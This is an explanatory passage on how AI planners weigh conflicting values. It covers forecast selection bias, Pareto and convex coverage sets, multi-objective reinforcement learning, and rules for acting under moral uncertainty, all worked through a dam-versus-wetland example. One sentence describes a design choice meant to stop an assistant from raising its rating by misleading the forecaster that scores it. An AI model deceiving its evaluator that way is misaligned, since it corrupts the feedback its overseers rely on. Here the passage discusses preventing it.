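A planner that chooses the option with the best forecast can overestimate its gain, even if its forecaster has no tendency towards optimism. In another experiment, Ni and colleagues had a language model predict the results of up to 32 sets of orders, and the player used the most promising set. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain from the chosen orders rose, but the actual gain did not.

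The plan with the highest forecast tends to score lower than predicted, partly because choosing the highest forecast favors plans that were overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose three plans all have a true score of 45, and the forecasts are 38, 46 and 56. The errors are −7, +1 and +11, which average less than 2 points. But a planner that picks the highest forecast chooses the third plan, which scores 11 points below its forecast.

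We can calculate the average size of this selection error. Let there be n equally good plans, and let each forecast have an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On average, the highest forecast exceeds the true score by

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Any of the n plans could have the highest forecast, which gives the factor n, and the other n − 1 forecasts must all be lower, which gives the power of Φ. The integral is about 0.85 for three plans and 1.54 for ten. If σ is 10, the excess is therefore about 8.5 points for three plans and 15.4 for ten. For a hundred plans it is about 25.

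If the plans aren't equally good, the average excess is usually smaller, because the plan with the highest forecast is often the best one. But errors can then lead to the wrong choice. Small works has a true prosperity score 5 points higher than late small works. If each forecast had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, late small works would look better about 36 per cent of the time.

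One remedy is to move every forecast towards the average, and to move the unreliable ones furthest. Suppose that plans of this kind have true scores averaging 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The dam's forecast is 70, with an error standard deviation of 20, and the forecast for small works is 60, with an error standard deviation of 5. If the true scores and errors are normally distributed, the estimate under Bayes' rule keeps only a share of each forecast's distance from 50. That share is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the dam, the share is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so its estimate falls to 54. For small works, it is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so its estimate falls only to 58 and is now higher than the dam's.

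These corrected estimates aren't too high on average, even for the plan that ranks highest, as long as the assumptions about the spread and the errors are right. A forecaster's past record could supply the error figures for forecasts of next month's river level, but no language model has a record of forecasts about valleys fifty years ahead.

### When one model forecasts and judges

The score a planner receives can contain two errors, one from predicting the branch and one from judging it. If each error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the two are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 14. When the planner picks the highest-scoring of three equally good plans, that plan's score is then too high by an average of 12 points. If the two errors are identical, their sum has a standard deviation of 20, and the average excess is 17 points. With ten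 plans, the average excess is 22 points for independent errors and 31 for identical ones.

When one language model both forecasts outcomes and judges them, its errors could coincide. A model trained on many success stories about dams might overestimate the jobs a new dam would create and also give too little weight to the families who would have to leave. A separate judge might notice that the forecast was unrealistic, but the same model is likely to rate it as plausible. Averaging ten of the model's answers would reduce the random error but not the error that all ten share.

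An error that affects every plan equally is less harmful. If the model overestimates prosperity by 10 points for every plan, the comparison between plans stays the same, although the planner will expect too much from whichever one it chooses.

Liang and colleagues argue that a forecaster's mistakes do limited damage during training if they don't depend on the answer being evaluated. They therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the forecaster's prompt, so that the assistant can't improve its rating by misleading the forecaster. They also tried using the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the forecaster in place of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

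That result doesn't settle whether one model can safely do everything. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B was both the world model and the simulated evaluator, but the outcomes were so simple that there was little chance of the same mistake affecting both roles. The comparison by Sun and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect either, because it changed both the chatbot and how the work was divided.

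Their forecaster also reads the answer it is meant to check, so a persuasive answer might produce a more favourable forecast. Sun and colleagues found that placing a harmful request inside a long story made its consequences harder to predict. A planner could reduce this risk by giving the forecaster a plain list of actions, without the arguments for taking them.

### Do language models rank values consistently?

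A judge also needs to rank values fairly consistently, or it will score the same branch differently on different occasions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the rankings that language models state with the rankings their choices imply. It covers 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

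The researchers got a model's stated ranking by asking it which of two values was more important, for every pair and in five different wordings. They got a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If the model chooses to report the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. They used the wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as is done for chess players.

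The two rankings showed little relation to each other. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the evidence suggests unrelated rankings more than reversed ones. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in their choices.

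The choices followed a pattern. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings inferred from Claude's choices had an agreement score of 0.76 across five settings, such as healthcare and education, while its stated rankings scored 0.55 across the five wordings. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. But the rankings depended on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked about seven places higher when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems.

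Different models also made different choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert someone, and the other two did not. A planner that used one of these models as its judge would adopt that model's priorities, perhaps without anyone having chosen them.

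These rankings depend on debatable steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each action. Human annotators broadly agreed with its labels in a sample of 150 dilemmas. But one action can have several values behind it, so an apparent preference for privacy may be due to another value behind the same action.

The questions also forced the models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the models had these options only in the direct questions, their stated rankings matched their choices much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they had the options in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

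The explanation is the number of comparisons left after Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings. In the direct questions, models gave a neutral answer between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, but the remaining answers reflected their firmer preferences, which predicted their forced choices fairly well. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking.

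The low correlations in the earlier study may therefore come partly from forcing models to rank values when they have no ranking. An answer of "depends" could indicate incomplete preferences, whereas "equal preference" indicates a tie. A planner that accepts only a choice between two options would treat either answer as a definite preference for one of them.

A language model's decision can also change when the prompt names the values behind each action. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how often models made the same decision in everyday dilemmas with and without those values in the prompt. Larger models and those with more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, were generally more consistent.

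Writing a judge's priorities into its instructions may not make it follow them more closely. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its prompt before the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models tested. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions improved the match by about 23 per cent with three values and only 4 per cent with six.

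The valley has only three value structures, so instructions might work better there. A safer design would have the language model score each branch by one value structure at a time and leave the weighing to an explicit rule that people can inspect and change.

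## Removing plans that are worse by every value

Once a planner has a separate score from each value structure, it can discard some plans before anyone decides how to weigh the values. For example, anyone who accepts the valley's scores and has no other concerns has no reason to choose late small works over small works.

### Dominance and the Pareto set

Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the average score that plan π receives from value structure i. Plan π dominates plan π′ if

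$$V_i(\pi)\ge V_i(\pi')\ \text{for every } i\quad\text{and}\quad V_i(\pi)>V_i(\pi')\ \text{for at least one } i.$$

The Pareto set, or Pareto front, contains every plan that no other available plan dominates. In the valley, these are the dam, the wetland and small works. Checking for dominance only requires comparing numbers in the same column, so it can be done without weights or a common scale. For example, doubling every prosperity score would leave the Pareto set unchanged.

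Removing dominated plans is safe if raising one score without lowering another always makes a plan better. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* argues that it is hard to think of a rule that breaks this condition without an unnatural idea of reward. But the childcare robot described earlier breaks it when it ranks equality first. If the two columns record how many toys Adam and Beth have, the robot ranks (0, 0) above (1, 0), so pruning would remove the plan it ranks higher. Its designer could fix this by giving equality its own column.

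Forecast errors make pruning less effective but not very dangerous. Suppose every score in the valley's table has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The small works plan would then appear to dominate the late small works plan only about 35 per cent of the time, because it would have to score better in all three columns. Usually the planner would keep a plan it could have dropped. Only about 2 per cent of the time would the late small works plan appear to dominate, causing the planner to drop the better plan.

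### Plans that no set of weights selects

Many planners combine scores with a weighted sum, and they can use an even smaller set, called the convex coverage set. It consists of the plans that are best for at least one choice of non-negative weights that add up to 1. If several plans have identical scores, the set needs only one of them. In the valley, this set contains only the dam and the wetland.

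To see why small works is missing, let p, n and c be the weights on prosperity, nature and community continuity. Small works scores 45 with any weights, because all three of its scores are 45. For it to be the best plan, neither the dam nor the wetland can score more than 45:

$$100p+40c\le 45\qquad\text{(dam)}$$

$$100n+50c\le 45\qquad\text{(wetland)}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives 100(p + n) + 90c ≤ 90. Since p + n = 1 − c, this becomes 100 − 10c ≤ 90, so c would have to be at least 1, which puts all the weight on community continuity. The wetland then scores 50, which is higher than small works, so no set of weights makes small works the best plan.

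Someone who explores the options by adjusting the weights will therefore never see small works recommended. Suppose they keep the weight on community continuity at 0.20 and gradually move the other 0.80 from nature to prosperity. The recommendation stays at the wetland until prosperity's weight reaches 0.41, then switches directly to the dam.

People can still have good reasons to prefer a plan like small works. The survey describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may choose the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no set of prices would make it the most valuable.

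Computing a set of plans takes longer than asking for weights and finding one plan, but the survey gives two reasons to do it. First, the weights may not be known at planning time. For example, a transport system may have to trade delays against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes every day. Second, people often find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. A committee might be unable to put a number on a beautiful view that a new train line would block, but still be able to choose between three proposed routes.

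The weights can also represent credences. In 1980, White and Kim translated multi-objective planning into planning with a partly hidden state. They assumed that only one objective is the true one and that the agent can never observe which. The agent's belief state gives each objective a probability, which acts as its weight. With a finite horizon, the best plan for a given belief is also the best plan for the matching weights. If the valley's columns shared a common scale, an agent that averaged them by credence could find a best plan in the convex coverage set, whatever its credences were.

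### Tossing a coin between plans

Suppose the system tosses a fair coin, building the dam on heads and restoring the wetland on tails. The coin toss's score vector is the average of the two plans' vectors, (50, 50, 45), so it dominates small works, although neither plan does alone.

The same thing happens in any problem where the planner may mix plans at random. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that the Pareto set then contains only plans that are best for some set of weights. There are infinitely many mixtures, but the planner can store the convex coverage set and build mixtures from it as needed. The survey therefore concludes that a planner needs the full Pareto set only if people want several plans to choose from, their rule may not be a weighted sum, and the plans can't involve chance.

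If a decision recurs, an agent can alternate between plans instead of flipping a coin. In an example adapted from White (1982), an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor above 0.5, alternating between the first two is better by both values than always taking (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating is worth about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10). A river authority could release water for the farms one year and for the meadows the next, but it can't alternate between a dam and a wetland.

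Random plans are controversial when the stakes are high. The survey notes that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Kolker and colleagues exclude random plans from their moral planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. In the valley, the coin toss also has balanced scores only on average. The valley would end up with either no nature or no prosperity, according to the table's scores.

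### Averaging before or after scoring

Whether the coin toss counts as balanced depends on the order of two operations. Let **G** be the score vector of a single branch and u the rule that turns a vector into one number. A planner can average the vectors over all branches and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each branch and then average the results:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

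Both orders give the same number for a weighted sum, but they can give very different numbers for other rules. For example, a rule might take the lower of the prosperity and nature scores, so that a plan does well only if it serves both.

| Plan | Averages first | Each branch first |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between dam and wetland | 50 | 0 |
| Small works, scoring 45 on both values in every branch | 45 | 45 |
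| Small works, with the risk of a great flood | 45 | 34.5 |
| Late small works, scoring 40 on both values in every branch | 40 | 40 |

The coin toss gets 50 if the planner averages first, but 0 if the planner scores each branch first, because the lower score is 0 in both branches. The third row uses the flood risk from the original example, where prosperity is 60 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. If nature scores 45 either way, the lower score is 45 without a great flood and 10 with one, which averages to 34.5.

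Averaging first makes sense when the same decision comes up many times and only the totals matter. If a ministry tossed a coin for each of a hundred similar valleys, it would end up with about fifty dams and fifty wetlands, giving the country plenty of both power and meadows. Scoring each branch first is more suitable for a decision that happens only once, or when each outcome has to be acceptable on its own. A patient, for example, goes through only one course of treatment. The people of a single valley will also live in only one branch, so a planner that wants their valley to be balanced should score each branch first. Some residents might still like the coin toss because it gives both sides an equal chance, but that kind of fairness is a separate value and would need its own score.

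The order also affects which plans the planner can safely remove. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto set is based on average scores, so it suits a planner that averages first. In the last two rows of the table, the small works plan dominates the late small works plan on average, but late small works is better when the planner scores each branch first. A planner that scores branches separately therefore needs a stricter test. For example, it can remove a plan if another does at least as well on every value in every pattern of weather, and better on some value in at least one pattern that could occur. Researchers have also defined solution sets based on whole distributions of results. The convex coverage set works with either order because it assumes a weighted sum.

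Scoring whole branches also makes planning harder, because the best next step can depend on what the agent has already collected. In an example from the survey, the agent tries to maximise the lower of two totals and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings its lower total to 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings its lower total to 5 instead of 4. The planner has to add these running totals to the state, which can greatly increase the number of states.

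### Finding the plans

The simplest way to find the convex coverage set is to reuse a planner built for a single reward. The method fixes a set of weights, replaces each reward vector with its weighted sum, uses the planner to find the best plan, and then repeats with other weights. It doesn't have to try all of the infinitely many sets of weights.

When prosperity and nature are the only values, the planner finds the dam with all the weight on prosperity and the wetland with all the weight on nature. These two plans tie at 50 each when the weights are equal, so the planner runs once more at that point. If it finds nothing above 50, it can stop, because each plan's score follows a straight line as the weight shifts from one value to the other. A plan that is no better than the dam with all the weight on prosperity, but ahead of it somewhere before the tie, must be even further ahead at the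 tie. The same is true on the wetland's side. Three runs are therefore enough here, though more values and more plans create many more ties to check.

The other main approach works backwards from the horizon in a single run, as dynamic programming does, but stores a set of vectors at each state instead of one number. To update a state, the planner considers each action and every way of choosing one stored vector from each possible next state:

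$$\mathcal{V}(s)=\text{prune}\left(\bigcup_a\Big\{\mathbf{r}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf{v}_{s'}\;:\;\mathbf{v}_{s'}\in\mathcal{V}(s')\Big\}\right)$$

Here **r** is the reward vector for the step, and $\mathcal{V}(s')$ is the set stored at the next state. Suppose the next ten years in the valley are equally likely to be dry or wet, and the planner has stored two vectors for each case. Leaving out the immediate reward, these give four combinations:

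| If dry (prosperity, nature) | If wet (prosperity, nature) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate the farms (80, 20) | Protect the farms (60, 10) | (70, 15) |
| Irrigate the farms (80, 20) | Let the meadows flood (30, 40) | (55, 30) |
| Rest the land (20, 60) | Protect the farms (60, 10) | (40, 35) |
| Rest the land (20, 60) | Let the meadows flood (30, 40) | (25, 50) |

None of the four plans dominates another, so the Pareto set includes them all. The convex coverage set excludes the third, because mixing the second and fourth equally gives an average of (40, 40).

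Without pruning, the number of plans grows quickly. With two actions in each state and two possible results for each action, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Pruning at each state removes many of these early. This is safe when the planner averages the scores for each value before comparing plans, because replacing part of a plan with something that dominates it can't lower any of the plan's average scores.

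*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* traces this approach to White, who adapted dynamic programming in 1982 to find Pareto sets. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, stores only the vectors that are best for some set of weights. Planners can shrink the sets further by allowing a small slack, ε. They then keep enough plans that every possible plan is at most ε better, on each value, than some plan in the set. If ε is 5, for example, a planner that kept the small works plan could drop one scoring (50, 44, 45).

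Even with small sets, these methods update every state. A model with thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, most of which no sensible plan would reach. *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2023) therefore extends two search algorithms to problems with several objectives. The extended algorithms, MOLAO* and MOLRTDP, begin at the initial state and explore only states that look promising. They judge this using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how well the agent could do from a given state. The estimate must be optimistic so that the search never overlooks a good plan. If even the optimistic estimate for a smaller dam upstream were (40, 30, 35), the planner could ignore that dam without forecasting its effects, because small works is better on every value.

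A common heuristic estimates the best result for each objective separately. For the valley, that could give (100, 100, 50), which is far too optimistic because no plan is best for both prosperity and nature. Chen and colleagues also tried heuristics that use sets of vectors to represent trade-offs. In their experiments, heuristic search did better than updating every state, and the heuristics that represented trade-offs guided the search better.

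They also identified a problem that doesn't arise with a single objective. A delivery van that waits at the depot forever takes unlimited time but burns no fuel. If time is the only cost, any plan that delivers the parcels is better than waiting, but if fuel is a separate cost, waiting forever is undominated because no plan uses less fuel. The algorithm may then never finish, or may include the useless plan in its answer. Chen and colleagues solve this by giving each cost an upper limit that no plan reaching the goal is known to exceed, and removing any plan that goes over a limit.

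### One network for every set of weights

All these methods need a model of the world that is small enough to search. In reinforcement learning, an agent can instead learn by trial and error, usually in a simulation. A preference-conditioned policy is a neural network that takes the current state and a set of weights on the values as input and chooses an action. The agent trains with many different weights, so a user can later enter new ones and get a different plan without retraining.

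Training an agent on enough different weights becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide them between two objectives, 286 among four and more than three million among sixteen. Park and Sung (2025) note in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most benchmarks have only two to four objectives. Their method compresses a long reward vector into a shorter one while the agent learns. Each compressed score is a weighted sum of all the original scores, with positive weights, plus a constant. A plan that is best for some weighting of the compressed scores is therefore also best for some positive weighting of the original ones, so no other plan dominates it.

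Park and Sung report that their method outperforms other ways of compressing rewards during learning, including in an environment with sixteen objectives. But compression settles some trade-offs before any user has expressed a view, because many weightings of the original sixteen objectives no longer correspond to any weighting of the compressed scores.

It may also be hard to train a single network to produce very different behaviours. In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a hypernetwork, a network that takes a set of weights on the values and generates the parameters of a separate policy network for that set. Hypernetworks can be unstable in training, so they blend the generated parameters with those of an ordinary policy network. They report that their plans cover the possible trade-offs better than those of rival methods.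 However, the training still maximises a weighted sum, so it does not steer the network towards a plan like small works.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule. This rule measures how far a plan falls short of an ideal point on each value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the plan mainly by the largest result. If the ideal point for the valley is (100, 100, 50) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 100 for the dam, 100 for the wetland and 55 for small works, so small works is the best of the three. Comparing shortfalls across values requires a common scale, as adding scores does.

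For small problems that a planner can solve exactly, Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights has exactly one best score vector and that every vector in the Pareto set is best for some weights. They also prove that small changes in the weights change the result only slightly, as long as no weight is too close to zero. These proofs don't cover the neural network version. On eight simulated tasks, that version had the best average rank among recent methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of plans dominates. But the method allows random plans and averages their outcomes before scoring them. In the valley, it would rank the coin toss, whose largest shortfall is 50, above small works.

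Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the reward vector itself. A teacher compares two short stretches of behaviour under stated weights, for example saying which is better if safety counts for 0.7 and speed for 0.3. The method fits a reward vector to the answers and then trains a preference-conditioned policy on it. In an energy-management task and a highway-driving task, it did better than training on the true rewards. People could find the comparisons hard, though, because they have to judge under hypothetical weights that they may not share.

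A network that accepts any weights doesn't necessarily perform well for all of them. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested a popular technique for getting more from the training data. When an agent tries for one trade-off and achieves another, the technique relabels the experience as if the agent had been asked for the one it achieved. For example, if a simulated hopping robot has to balance speed against energy use but falls over after a few steps, the technique labels those steps as if they showed the trade-off the user wanted.

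Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. It harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, helped in one and made no clear difference in 16. They counted a set of weights as abandoned if the agent scored less than 90 per cent of its score without relabelling. In the harmed combinations, the agents abandoned an average of 69 per cent of the possible weights. They had learned to perform well only on the narrow range of trade-offs that they happened to achieve in training.

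Inaccurate learning doesn't seem to be the cause, because the networks' prediction errors were smaller for relabelled data than for the original data in 34 of the 36 combinations. The amount of relabelling mattered more. In one hopping task, relabelling up to half of the data did no harm, but relabelling all of it caused a collapse.

The solution was to mix 75 per cent of the requested weights with 25 per cent of the achieved ones. If the user asked for weights of (0.5, 0.5) and the agent achieved (0.9, 0.1), the label becomes (0.6, 0.4). This restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the abandoned share from 69 to 6 per cent, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse. The tasks had only two or three objectives, so the experiments don't show whether the solution would work with many more.

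Anyone who relies on such a network should test it across the whole range of weights. A planner for the valley could work well for users who care mostly about prosperity and badly for everyone else, and still give a confident recommendation for any weights they enter.

### The plans that remain

Pruning becomes less useful as the number of values grows. Suppose a hundred plans have independent, random scores. On average, about five plans remain after pruning with two values, and about fourteen with three. With ten values, at least ninety remain on average, because one plan has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten. Fewer plans remain if the values tend to rise and fall together, and more if they conflict.

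The result also depends on having the right list of values. Late small works does worse than small works on all three of the valley's values, but it gives residents several more years before anyone builds anything. If residents decide this delay matters, adding a fourth score for it could put late small works back in the Pareto set. A planner should keep a record of the plans it removes, in case someone later identifies a value it left out.

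The dam, wetland and small-works plans for the valley remain, and dominance can't rank them. Choosing among them requires a further judgement about how much each value structure should count, or how badly a plan is allowed to do by any one value structure.

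## Combining conflicting verdicts into one choice

The choice is now between the dam, the wetland and small works. Philosophers have worked out rules for combining conflicting verdicts when someone doesn't know which moral theory is true. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that the right rule depends on whether the theories only rank the options, score them on separate scales, or score them on a common scale.

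### Following the most credible value structure

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to choose the best option under the value structure with the highest credence. In the valley, prosperity has the highest credence, at 0.45, so the system builds the dam. The rule doesn't need a common scale, which appeals to people who doubt that one exists.

This rule's recommendation depends on how finely someone divides the value structures. Suppose the system divides "prosperity" into two standards, one based on income and one on wealth, and splits its credence equally between them. Both still favour the dam, but each now has a credence of 0.225. Nature now has the highest credence, at 0.35, so the system restores the wetland, although nothing about the valley has changed.

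Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice on which they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues answer that any real person would then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory, because even close variants conflict somewhere. In their example, Tracy has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which counts everyone's benefits equally. She also has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, because she doesn't know how much extra weight is right. She should choose the more equal distribution according to all 98 versions, but the rule requires her to follow utilitarianism.

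Choosing the plan that is most likely to be best avoids this problem. In the valley, that plan is the wetland, because nature and community continuity both rank it first and have a combined credence of 0.55. But this rule also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. A third is slightly wrong either way. Both rules reject the third option because no theory ranks it first, even though it is the only one that doesn't risk being extremely wrong.

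### Maximising the credence-weighted score

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend takes stakes into account. It multiplies each score by the credence in its value structure and adds the results:

$$E(\pi)=\sum_i C_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in value structure i, and $V_i(\pi)$ is plan π's average score under that structure. The dam gets 0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 40 = 53. The wetland and small works each get 45, so the system chooses the dam.

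This rule can choose a compromise. If Susan scores a permissible act 0, a slight wrong −1 and an extreme wrong −10, the cautious option averages −1 and the others average −5 each. Small works loses in the valley only because its scores are too low, and it would beat the dam if it scored 60 in every column.

The main argument for the rule is that people should handle moral doubt as they handle other doubt. Even if moral truths aren't matters of chance, people can assign probabilities to moral claims, as they can to mathematical ones. If you haven't worked out the thousandth digit of π, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what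 makes something a person. If factual and moral doubt required different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

One objection is that an unlikely value structure with extreme scores can determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the system gives 1 per cent credence to a view that scores the dam at −10,000 and the other plans at 0. That view alone takes 100 points off the dam's expected score, which puts it far behind the others. Defenders can reply that the problem lies with expected values in general, not with moral doubt, since a 1 per cent chance of a disaster scored at −10,000 would also rule out the dam.

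### The common-scale problem

A more basic objection is that the valley's three columns have no common scale. Doubling every nature score raises the wetland to 80 and small works to about 61, while the dam stays at 53. The wetland ranks first once the nature scores grow by about 23 per cent.

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this difficulty with a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. They trained an agent that divided its credence between utilitarianism, which counted the people harmed, and deontology, a rule-based theory that penalized only harm the agent itself caused. The researchers could set deontology's penalty for diverting the trolley at −1 or −10. Both numbers represent the same preference, but the agent made very different choices depending on which one they used.

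MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can sometimes compare very different values. In their example, Rebecca doesn't know whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can have a life full of pleasure with almost no self-realisation, or the reverse. She can also have a life with nearly the maximum of both, giving up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Most people would tell her to take the last option, which suggests that they have at least a rough common scale for the two values. But the example is extreme, and the same intuition doesn't help us decide how many meadows are worth a factory.

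Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts for scores on a shared scale, or inferring the scale from what the experts say an uncertain agent should do. The other approach is to construct a scale from the scores themselves.

### Variance normalisation

Variance normalisation adjusts the scores so that each value structure has the same spread. The planner finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each column, then computes

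$$S(\pi)=\sum_i C_i\,\frac{V_i(\pi)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Doubling the nature scores also doubles their standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Ecoffet and Lehman defend the rule by arguing that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units, a principle they call proportional say.

For the three remaining plans, the standard deviation is 40.9 for prosperity, 40.9 for nature and 4.1 for community continuity. The wetland scores 0.16, small works −0.07 and the dam −0.09. The wetland wins because the rule gives the 10-point range in community continuity the same weight as the 100-point range in each of the other two values.

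This looks like a mistake if the choice matters less for the community than for prosperity or nature. Defenders can reply that points in different columns were never comparable, so nobody knows whether 10 points of community continuity is a small amount. A record of other decisions could help settle this. If most decisions change the community score by 80 points, then a 10-point change is small for that score.

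*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) discusses a proposal of this kind from Kyle Bogosian, which is to calculate the standard deviation over a representative set of actions. The paper uses only the options at hand because a representative set is hard to choose. If the standard deviation across many decisions were about 40 for all three value structures, the result for the valley would match the weighted sum and the dam would win.

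Takeshita and colleagues applied the method to language models trained on examples of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They report that the combined judgements were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods. But their comparison with an earlier system relied on three doctoral students, and the "utilitarian" examples recorded only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected.

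Dividing by the standard deviation only changes the weights in a weighted sum, so this rule can't select small works either, whatever the credences are.

### Rules that use only rankings

Some value structures, such as a set of duties, may only rank the plans. Voting rules can still combine such rankings.

Pairwise majority compares two plans at a time. A plan wins a comparison if the value structures that rank it higher have more than half the credence. The wetland beats the dam by 0.55 to 0.45, because nature and community continuity both rank it higher, and it beats small works by the same margin. The rule picks the wetland without using any scores.

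Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the ranking for nature were wetland, dam, small works, and the ranking for community continuity were small works, wetland, dam, while the ranking for prosperity stayed the same. The dam would then beat small works by 0.80 to 0.20, small works would beat the wetland by 0.65 to 0.35, and the wetland would beat the dam by 0.55 to 0.45. The planner could ignore the narrowest victory and choose the dam, but it would need a reason for that extra rule.

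The Borda count, the points system from the diesel-car example, always gives an answer, though plans can tie. The planner weights each value structure's points by credence:

$$B(\pi)=\sum_i C_i\,n_i(\pi)$$

where $n_i(\pi)$ is the number of plans that value structure i ranks below π. The dam gets 2 points from prosperity and none from the others, for a total of 0.90. The wetland gets 2 points from nature and 2 from community continuity, for 1.10. Small works is second in every column and gets 1.00, so the wetland wins narrowly.

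MacAskill has proposed a weighted Borda count for theories that only rank options or have no common scale. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this method seems to turn rankings into scores implicitly. A plan loses one point for each step down a ranking, whether it destroys a single meadow or all of them. Supporters can reply that equal steps are the least arbitrary choice when the planner has only a ranking, but the gap in points between two plans then depends on which other plans are on the list.

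### How a plan nobody wants can change the choice

The small works plan dominates the late small works plan, but putting the late plan back on the list changes the winner under both the Borda count and variance normalisation.

| Plan | Borda, three plans | Borda, four plans | Variance, three plans | Variance, four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.90 | 1.55 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Wetland | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
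| Small works | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Late small works | – | 0.80 | – | −0.44 |

Under the Borda count, small works gains a full point because every value structure ranks late small works below it. The wetland gains only 0.55 points because prosperity ranks it last. Small works therefore moves from second place to first.

Under variance normalisation, late small works' score of only 30 for community continuity raises that column's standard deviation from 4.1 to 7.4. This reduces the value of the wetland's 10-point lead over the dam in that column from 0.49 to 0.27. The dam's combined lead in the other two columns is 0.24 with three plans and 0.28 with four. Adding late small works therefore takes the dam from losing to the wetland by about 0.25 to winning by about 0.01.

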